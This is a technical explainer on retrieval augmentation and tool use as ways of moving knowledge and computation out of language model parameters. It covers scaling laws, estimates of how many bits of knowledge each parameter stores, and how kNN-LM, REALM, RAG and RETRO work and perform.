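# Retrieval and tool use as ways to move capability out of a language model's parameters

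## What does it mean to move capability out of a model's weights?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Without outside help, everything the model can do comes from its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Engineers can also offload some knowledge or computation, which means keeping it outside the weights for the model to use while answering. In retrieval augmentation, they give the model passages from a library of documents before it answers. In tool use, they let the model write a request that another program carries out.

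Offloading complicates the scaling hypothesis, the claim that AI progress comes mainly from applying more compute, data and parameters to general methods. A small model that can search a good collection of documents can answer questions that would otherwise require a much larger model. People disagree about whether this supports the hypothesis or undermines it, partly because "scaling" can refer to the number of parameters, the cost of training, or all compute.

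### Parameters, tokens and compute

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. If "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" often enough in the text, the adjustments make "Paris" a likely continuation of that phrase. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state in this way, without looking anything up.

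The cost of all this is easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running a model with N parameters over one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which traces how far each parameter contributed to the error, and that costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text the training compute is

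C ≈ 6ND

For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, a learned router picks only some of the parameters for each token, so N is the number of parameters used per token.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, or 140 billion for a model of Chinchilla's size. Kaplan and colleagues add a term that grows with the number of tokens in context. This term hardly matters for short prompts, but in their standard architecture it equals the 2N term when the number of tokens reaches twelve times the width of the model's internal vectors. Retrieval lengthens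 prompts, so it can make this term significant.

### The parametric scaling law

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, L: the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the right token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final losses with a simple formula:

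L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀

L₀ is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α, β and L₀ from the data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed part of the data from a published figure and found that the original fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366 and L₀ = 1.817. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a parameter term of 0.081, a data term of 0.075 and a predicted loss of 1.97. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens, has a parameter term of 0.050, a data term of 0.132 and a predicted loss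 of 2.00. Gopher's predicted loss is slightly worse even though it is four times larger than Chinchilla and used a similar amount of training compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would not get below a loss of about 1.95.

With these exponents, halving the parameter term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes nearly seven times as much text.

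With a fixed compute budget C, more parameters mean fewer training tokens, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Chinchilla nearly satisfies this condition. For Gopher, βB/D^β is almost three times αA/N^α, which means it was trained on too little text for its size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that, under the same condition, the best model size grows as C to the power β/(α+β). With the corrected values, that exponent is 0.51, so a budget 100 times larger calls for roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

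That ratio only minimises loss for a given *training* budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often deliberately go far above it, because a small model with a long training run takes little compute to run afterwards. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well as a whole, but that when researchers fit it to small runs and extrapolate to larger ones, the errors grow with the gap in compute.

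More important for offloading, the formula has no variable for anything that a system consults after training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds one, R, the number of tokens in the collection from which the system retrieves. It subtracts a term that depends on R, N and D. L₀ is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the preceding text, so a system that also retrieves documents can have a lower loss. For example, the opening date of an obscure bridge may be unguessable from the sentence that leads up to it but obvious once the system has retrieved the right page.

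### Looking up a fact

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Forth Bridge opened. Without retrieval, the model has to produce the date from its parameters. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, write this as y = f(x), where x is the question and y is the answer. With retrieval, it becomes y = f(x, z), where z is text that a separate component, the retriever, has found.

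Most of the work in retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. An engineer cuts a collection of documents into passages, and a neural network called an embedder converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar topics get vectors that point in similar directions. An index arranges the vectors for fast search, and the passages and index together form the datastore.

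The embedder converts the incoming question into a vector too, and the retriever finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. (Older retrievers score passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words.) The system pastes the best few passages into the prompt before the question; Singh and colleagues use five. The model then predicts an answer token by token, as usual, but now its prompt contains "1890".

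A model that uses retrieval still needs its parameters to interpret what it retrieves. A search for "Forth Bridge" will probably also return something on the nearby Forth Road Bridge, and the model has to tell the two apart using reading skills it learned in training. The embedder also has parameters. Singh and colleagues train models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and use an 8-billion-parameter embedder with all of them. In such a set-up, some of the capability moved out of the model has gone into another network.

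Retrieval adds little computation per question. Five passages of 200 tokens each add 1,000 tokens to the prompt, and a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to process them. Doing this for roughly four billion questions would take as much computation as the training run did.

Retrieval systems usually paste text into the prompt because this works with any model. Asai and colleagues describe two other designs. RETRO, a DeepMind system, feeds retrieved text into the model's intermediate layers, which requires changes to the architecture and further training. kNN-LM leaves the input unchanged and blends the model's next-token probabilities with those from similar contexts in the datastore, which requires an index entry for every token in the datastore.

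### Handing over a calculation

Now suppose the question is 48,731 × 6,297. A model could try to produce the digits directly. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, describes how a network might learn to do this. A small network trained on little data will memorise sums, because storing tens of thousands of them may take no more room than encoding the method of addition. But no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough data the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn arithmetic itself. On this account, a network trained at a large enough scale stores an algorithm in its parameters instead of a table of answers.

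A tool call makes the algorithm unnecessary. The model's instructions or training examples establish that a Python interpreter is available. Instead of an answer, the model emits a line of code, `print(48731 * 6297)`. This is ordinary text, produced one token at a time, and does nothing by itself. The harness, the program that runs around the model, recognises the line as a call, stops the generation and passes the code to the interpreter, which returns 306859107. The harness adds that number to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. If the result is an error message, the model can read it and try again.

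In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) define a tool roughly as a function of an outside program, for which the model generates the call and its arguments. The definition is broad enough to include a retriever, and making the retriever a tool changes how a system behaves. In the Forth Bridge example, an engineer decided that every question triggers a search. When search is a tool, the model has to decide whether to search, what to type and when to stop, and these decisions all depend on its parameters.

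### Knowledge, computation and notes

Published scores "with tools" often lump together three different kinds of help.

Looking up knowledge gives a model information about the world that may not have been in its training data, or appeared there too rarely for the model to retain. The value of a lookup depends on what the datastore contains. If the page on the bridge is missing, the model can't retrieve the date, however well it searches.

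Running a computation in an interpreter gives the model an exact procedure that takes almost no compute, but it adds no facts of that kind. The product of two numbers follows from the numbers, so a sufficiently accurate model could have worked it out itself, given enough steps.

Working notes are a separate case because they stand in for memory during a task. A model can attend only to a limited stretch of text at once, its context, and a long job can overflow it. Suppose a system has to check 400 contracts for conflicting clauses. It can write a line or two on each contract to a file, drop the contract from its context and read the file back at the end. The notes contain only what the system has already read or derived, so a model with a long enough context might not need them. The file may still look like a datastore from outside, particularly if the system searches it with an embedder.

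A single tool can be of more than one kind. Wang and colleagues point out that a search engine both fetches documents and computes which ones are relevant, and that a single database query can read data, change it or do calculations. A tool can also be another neural network, such as a translation model. In that case the capability has moved from one set of parameters to another, which also cost money to train.

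### Three versions of the scaling claim

The advice to put parameters first comes from Kaplan and colleagues, although they held that model size, data and compute must all grow together. Their fits implied that a tenfold increase in compute budget should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the advice partly to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

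It would count against this version if a small model with a datastore or an interpreter matched a much larger one across a wide range of tasks. A match only on questions of fact would show only that parameters are a poor place to store facts. It would support this version if larger models gained at least as much from the same tools as small ones do, so that the gap between them remained. Settling this requires giving both models the same tools, because comparing a small model with search to a large one without it doesn't show how well the large one would do with search.

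Chinchilla fits the view that capability depends on training compute. With the same compute budget as Gopher and a quarter of the parameters, it did better on a large range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. On this view, a useful measure of a technique is its compute multiplier, or how many times more training compute a model would need to match the gain without the technique. If retrieval had a multiplier of two at every scale, the curve relating compute to capability would shift, but training compute would still predict which of two similarly equipped systems is better. If the multiplier shrank towards one as models grew, that would suggest that training eventually provides whatever retrieval adds. A multiplier that kept growing would undermine the view, and so would large gains from changing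 only the harness around a finished model.

However, the accounting is awkward because the embedder and the index use compute, as does any training that teaches a model to use tools. Retrieval may also fit inside the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that it effectively increases the number of training tokens a model sees, by a factor of about ten in the RETRO work, so the gain might show up as a larger D.

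The widest version counts all the compute spent on general methods. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described his form of it, the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dates the hypothesis to 2017 and considers it essentially the same as Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors to do with numerical stability. Patel objected that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that now follows pretraining, has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that performance on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning training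 time.

All seven of his factors concern training. To cover offloading, the claim has to include the operations a system performs while answering, including those of the index and the interpreter. This broader claim would gain support if results kept improving with larger datastores and longer searches, and if the same methods worked across fields. It would lose support if the gains levelled off early, or if each new field needed its own hand-built tools. A need for hand-built tools would be closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes this form to the DeepMind of 2020 and describes it as the view that researchers must invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, even if each part then benefits from scale.

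It is unclear whether calculators fit this version of the hypothesis. People wrote the multiplication routine by hand, it uses hardly any compute, and it does not improve with more. A defender can argue that the general method is the model's learned ability to use whatever program is available, and that the routine is just part of the model's environment. A critic can reply that the calculator is exact because of human design, which should be unimportant if the hypothesis is right.

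## How much factual knowledge can the weights hold?

Whether looking facts up is worthwhile depends partly on how much space they take in the weights. Researchers measure that space in bits. Storing a value picked at random from V equally likely options takes log₂ V bits, so a choice between two options takes one bit. This is hard to measure with web text, because nobody knows how many separate facts the text contains, or whether a model that answers correctly has stored the answer or guessed it from other information. Several groups have therefore trained models on made-up facts.

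### Measuring capacity with invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, then wrote these facts in English sentences. A birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits, and an employer, one of 263, takes 8. The five choices come to about 47 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on this text, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

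The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes and in three architectures. They reached this capacity only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The models stored usable knowledge and not just strings of text, since after some further training they could answer direct questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

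Two bits is a lot for a parameter to hold. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded every parameter to 8 bits, the models lost no capacity, so they were storing a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. A developer can therefore add room for facts without adding much inference compute.

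Ordinary training text is much less favourable than these biographies because most of it contains little worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of junk, the capacity for useful facts dropped by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. With 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, the drop was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the drop at 100 exposures to a factor of 2, because the models learned which source was worth storing.

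Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, by measuring something slightly different. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and treated memorisation as compression. For example, a token drawn from 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits to write down. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, a compression program using the model needs only 2 bits, so the model has memorised 8. The total over all the data rises as the dataset grows, then levels off at the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

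The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures raw storage of exact sequences, in models of up to about 7 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits measures facts the model can recognise when the wording changes, which is closer to what answering a factual question requires. Neither figure implies that a model trained on real text uses all its capacity for facts. Morris and colleagues found that once ordinary text exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about particular passages and more about general patterns. They give the example of a current model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit per 500 training tokens.

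### Does capacity grow faster than the parameter count?

If a model can store a constant 2 bits per parameter, the number of facts it can hold grows in proportion to its size. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports the same proportionality in small transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models. However, *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appeared to show a much better result.

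One group looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, using sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier groups had, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed (the length of its internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The largest set contains about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 parameters in the body of the network were enough to memorise it, which would be over 150 bits per parameter.

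But that count leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every person or place its own token, so the table grew with the facts. The table made up 25% of all parameters for the smallest set and 99% for the largest. When all parameters are counted, the six largest sets come to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off.

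One of their follow-up tests suggests that the table was storing the facts. They held the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the table. The body of the network then had to grow from a width of 6 to 45 to compensate.

With the table included, the models store about 2.2 bits per parameter before the cut and 1.8 after it. Careful training helps a model reach the limit, but the evidence so far, which comes from sets of under 50,000 facts, still puts that limit near 2 bits per parameter.

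### The price of a billion dates

Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can narrow an institution's founding year to a range of about 500 years, but specifying the exact year still takes about 9 bits. A billion founding years therefore take 9 billion bits, or 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits each. If the model has seen each fact only 100 times in training, each parameter holds 1 bit, and the same facts take 9 billion parameters.

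The names also take up storage. In Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, each name requires roughly the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible names to names in use. If the names of the billion institutions come from a pool a thousand times larger, each name adds 10 bits, which more than doubles the total storage needed.

Training also takes a lot of compute. If each fact takes one 15-token sentence, then 1,000 exposures to each of a billion facts take 15 trillion tokens, over ten times Chinchilla's training text. Training a 4.5-billion-parameter model on this text, which would teach it only dates, takes about 4 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, or two-thirds of Chinchilla's training compute.

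Allen-Zhu and Li draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same constant. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, which can store 14 billion bits, could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They believe the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they did not measure the amount.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, reach a much larger figure for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimate that memorising it would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They extrapolated from models of at most half a billion parameters, and their own tests show capacity still rising until about 1,000 passes. Basareh and colleagues also criticise the study's limited tuning. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters could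 store 133 bits per Wikidata fact, far more than a date needs. If the average fact took 20 bits, memorising Wikidata would require 150 billion parameters, which is large but within the range of existing models.

Lu and colleagues trained models on a table of real companies and found that redundant facts did not always save room. A fact and its reverse, such as a company's registration number and the company that has that number, took as much room as two unrelated facts. The same was true of the difference between two companies' longitudes, even though it can be calculated from the longitudes. Models did save room when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and its type code. A count of the independent facts in a body of text can therefore understate the room a model uses to store them.

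### Rare facts

A model's capacity limits how many facts it can hold, and how often facts appear in the training text determines whether it gets near that limit. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that models reproduce more of the passages that are repeated more often in that text. Lu and colleagues found that later training overwrites earlier facts, which particularly affects facts that seldom reappear.

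Fame helps models recall a subject's name more than its date. Li found that models could name obscure institutions and landmarks 30% of the time and date them 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the rates rose to 73% and 47%. A text that mentions a famous bridge usually gives its name but seldom its opening year, so the name appears far more often in training data. On 20 questions about bridges, models gave the opening year much less often than the bridges' prominence would predict.

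Larger models know more rare facts, but their accuracy on these facts improves slowly with size. Li reports that Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, and that this relationship explains 98% of the variation within BLOOM, a family of open models. Each further gain of the same number of points requires multiplying the parameters again. This is compatible with capacity growing in proportion to size, because a few facts account for most mentions and a vast number hardly appear. A model ten times larger may store ten times as many facts, but most of the additional facts are obscure.

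### Have newer models learned to store facts more efficiently?

Developers have become much better at improving small models. Li describes a trend called the Densing Law, in which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the trend also applied to factual knowledge, the case for moving facts out of the weights would weaken every year.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to measure how much models know. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest, and almost no model can answer the hardest. The questions cover facts such as the founding year of a museum or the field of a little-cited computer scientist, and Li removed any that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation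 in scores (R² = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would suggest.

Li then added release dates for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. In this data, a model twice the size scores about 4.5 points higher. Under the Densing Law, a model of fixed size should therefore gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size.

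Li's explanation is that reasoning is a procedure, and a better procedure can take up less room, whereas a fact such as the year a student contest began can't be derived from anything else. Models scored an average of 2.3 points higher across 30 pairs when they reasoned before answering, but the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier.

This result calls for caution because it is the work of a single author, and the upper end of the confidence interval still allows a gain of 4 points a year, which would be slow but useful. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a larger reference model missed them after a smaller one had got them right, which favours a clean relationship with size.

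The test is also unreliable for individual models. Li uses it to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret, but the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of each estimate to three times it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that is 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters. Refusals distort the estimates further, because the test scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

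### Why a lookup rule stays small

A model needs more parameters to store more facts, but not to look up more facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves both claims for a simple setting, in which a model has to give the right value for any person and attribute in a database. The database lists n people, each with the same k attributes, and attribute i has Vᵢ possible values.

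Suppose that it has N parameters of b bits each and no tools. There are at most 2^(bN) ways to set its parameters, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. But there are (V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₖ)ⁿ possible databases, and each needs a different set of answers. For the model to be able to learn any of them, there must be at least as many settings as databases. Taking logarithms gives

bN ≥ n(log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + … + log₂ Vₖ)

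The right-hand side is the number of bits in the database. Doubling the number of people doubles the number of parameters needed, whatever the architecture or training method. Houliston and colleagues suggest replacing b with about 2, since trained models store much less than their parameters could in theory.

With a tool, the model only has to turn a question into a query. Asked "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it recognises from the words around the name that the question is about a birthplace. It starts a birthplace query, copies in the name, and sends the query to the database. The database returns "Germany", which the model copies into its answer. None of these steps depends on how many people the database contains. Houliston and colleagues show that a transformer with at most eight layers can carry them out, with a number of parameters that grows at most with the square of the number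 of attributes, such as birthplace. The number of attributes matters because the model has to recognise each type of question.

They also trained small models to do both tasks, using four attributes per person. The models without a tool needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. For the models with a tool, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Below that point, these models memorised their database and did badly on a new one. Above it, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the same switch for arithmetic.

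The lower bound applies to arbitrary facts. When Houliston and colleagues made the facts correlated, smaller models could memorise them. The result for tools shows that a suitable set of parameters exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the database always returns the right value, and that each question follows a fixed template and contains the exact name to copy, unlike a question about when "the big red railway bridge near Edinburgh" opened.

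## How did small models with a text database match much larger ones?

Engineers built working lookup systems years before Houliston and colleagues proved that a lookup rule needs few parameters. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups attached larger and larger text collections to small language models. In the best-known result, DeepMind's 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO predicted text about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Retrieval improved prediction, but by much less than the difference in size suggests, and a good part of the gain came from text that appeared in both the datastore and the tests.

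### Letting similar contexts vote

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) started with a trained model of 247 million parameters. Without changing its weights, they ran it once more over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position, they saved the model's vector for the preceding words and the word that came next. These pairs form the datastore of their system, kNN-LM.

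To predict a word in a new text, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 saved vectors closest to the vector for the current context. Each of these neighbours votes for the word that followed it, with a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is the squared distance between the two vectors. The votes add up to a probability distribution, p_kNN, which the system mixes with the model's own distribution, p_LM:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

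Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text. With that value, if the model gives "1890" a probability of 2% after "The Forth Bridge opened in" and the neighbours give it 80%, the mixture gives it 21.5%.

On held-out Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The improvement is surprising because the datastore contained only text that the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that it is easier to recognise that two contexts call for the same word than to predict the word. An English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have the same continuations without knowing any of his titles. Retrieval helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated the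 training text. But memory explains only part of the gain. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of it without retrieval.

A second experiment came closer to replacing training with lookup. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another of the same design on all 3 billion. The first had a perplexity of 19.59 and the second 15.17. When they gave the first model a datastore built from the 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, better than the second model's. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size can store only about 500 million bits of facts, so the datastore probably supplied details that the weights had no room for.

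### Training the retriever

kNN-LM adds the neighbours' votes after the model has finished its own computation, so the model can't interpret what the system retrieved. *REALM* (2020) describes a system that gives the model whole passages to read and also trains the retriever. During pretraining, REALM hides some words y in a sentence, uses the rest of the sentence x to retrieve passages z, and predicts the hidden words from both:

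p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

The sum runs over the passages, and training adjusts both factors. If a page about the Forth Bridge makes the hidden word "1890" more probable, training makes the retriever more likely to pick that page for similar sentences, so nobody has to label which passages are relevant. But every change to the retriever makes the stored vectors out of date, so the system has to keep recomputing them.

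*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) combined an already pretrained model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia and fine-tuned the system, or trained it further, on particular tasks. The system achieved the best results at the time on three question-answering tests. The title's abbreviation, RAG, became the common name for retrieval augmentation in general.

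### How RETRO works

These systems searched at most a few billion tokens. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) wanted a datastore several hundred times larger. To make this possible, their model, RETRO, retrieves once for every 64-token chunk instead of once for every token, and its retriever never changes. Indexing Wikipedia takes 15 terabytes for kNN-LM and 215 gigabytes for RETRO. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) also identifies retrieval by chunks as a basic reason for RETRO's success.

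To build the datastore, Borgeaud and colleagues cut all the documents into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an existing network that represents text as vectors, turns each chunk into a search key. Under each key, the datastore holds the chunk and its continuation, the next 64 tokens of the same document. Because BERT's weights stay frozen, the keys never go out of date, so the researchers could look up the neighbours of every training chunk in advance.

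RETRO reads text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, split into 32 chunks. BERT embeds each chunk, and the retriever finds the closest keys in the datastore. During training, it retrieves two neighbours and their continuations for each chunk, a total of 256 tokens. A small encoder network turns these tokens into vectors, taking into account the chunk used for the search.

The main network uses these vectors through an operation called chunked cross-attention, which Borgeaud and colleagues inserted at about every third layer. At each position in the text, the network compares its vector with those of the retrieved tokens, gives the most relevant ones the largest weights, and adds a weighted mixture of them to its vector. Later layers can then use the retrieved information as they would anything else in the text.

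This design must not expose the words the model is supposed to predict. BERT uses all 64 tokens of chunk 5 to find the chunk's neighbours, so those neighbours could reveal words in chunk 5. RETRO therefore uses them only to predict chunk 6. Cross-attention to them runs from the last position of chunk 5, which predicts the first token of chunk 6, to the second-to-last position of chunk 6. The first chunk of a sequence gets no retrieved text. During training, the nearest match to chunk 5 could also be chunk 5 itself, with chunk 6 as its continuation, so RETRO discards neighbours from the same document.

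The continuations mattered more than the matching chunks, since the way a similar document continued is often the best guide to what comes next. In a test with a small model, the matching chunks alone gave 22% of the full improvement from retrieval, and the continuations alone gave 56%.

### RETRO's results

Borgeaud and colleagues trained models of about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, with and without retrieval, on 419 billion tokens each. RETRO's datastore held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently.

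On C4, a collection of web pages, retrieval improved the score of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 0.78 to 0.66 (lower is better). A RETRO model with 425 million parameters scored 0.77, slightly better than the largest model without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues say that retrieval helped about as much as having ten times as many parameters, and that the gain stayed constant as models grew. On C4 the proportional gain was nearly constant, at 16% for the smallest model and 15% for the largest, but on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gain shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 as models grew.

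The comparison with GPT-3 comes from the Pile, a benchmark made up of many kinds of text. Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO, with 25 times fewer parameters, performed comparably to GPT-3 and to Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs. RETRO beat GPT-3 on 13 of 16 subsets and Jurassic-1 on 10. The table gives the scores in bits per byte for the three subsets on which retrieval helped most, followed by the six on which RETRO lost to Jurassic-1.

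| Subset of the Pile | 7B model without retrieval | RETRO 7.5B | GPT-3 175B | Jurassic-1 178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.645 | 0.358 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 1.163 | 0.890 |
| PubMed Central articles | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.579 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.838 | 0.680 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.371 | 1.037 |
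| Film subtitles | 0.974 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.879 |
| NIH grant abstracts | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.612 | 0.590 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.946 | 0.857 |
| US patent backgrounds | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.566 | 0.537 |

Retrieval hardly helped with mathematics problems or chat logs. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages were unhelpful there, partly because of what the database contained and partly because of the search. Retrieval roughly halved the loss on code and old books, which exist in many copies.

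Much of the advantage over GPT-3 did not come from retrieval. The 7-billion-parameter model without a datastore already beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 subsets. Its training text included a large share of books and some code, which probably helped on the book and code subsets.

GPT-3 was also a poor benchmark for how many parameters a task needs, because OpenAI trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model without retrieval could have matched GPT-3's loss with 40 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many, if it were trained on 800 billion tokens. That would have taken about 60% of GPT-3's training compute. The estimate is rough because the formula describes DeepMind's models, not OpenAI's.

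The factor of 25 compares only parameter counts, so it also leaves out the cost of storing the datastore. RETRO's weights take up 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the index for its full datastore takes up 93 terabytes, about 6,000 times as much. Even so, storing text may well be a better use of money than training a larger model.

The fairest comparison is between the two DeepMind models. The one with retrieval has only 8% more parameters, but it scored much better on average across the 16 subsets (0.67 bits per byte versus 0.77) and at least slightly better on every subset.

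However, the Pile tests only how well a model predicts the next token. Borgeaud and colleagues also fine-tuned RETRO on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. It answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for the model without retrieval. Fusion-in-Decoder, an earlier system designed for question answering, reached 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO relied too little on the passages it retrieved.

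RETRO also probably didn't move much knowledge out of the weights. With retrieval switched off, the largest RETRO model scored 0.78 on C4, the same as the model trained without a datastore. RETRO had apparently learned as much from its training text as the other model, and the datastore served as additional memory.

### Atlas and few-shot question answering

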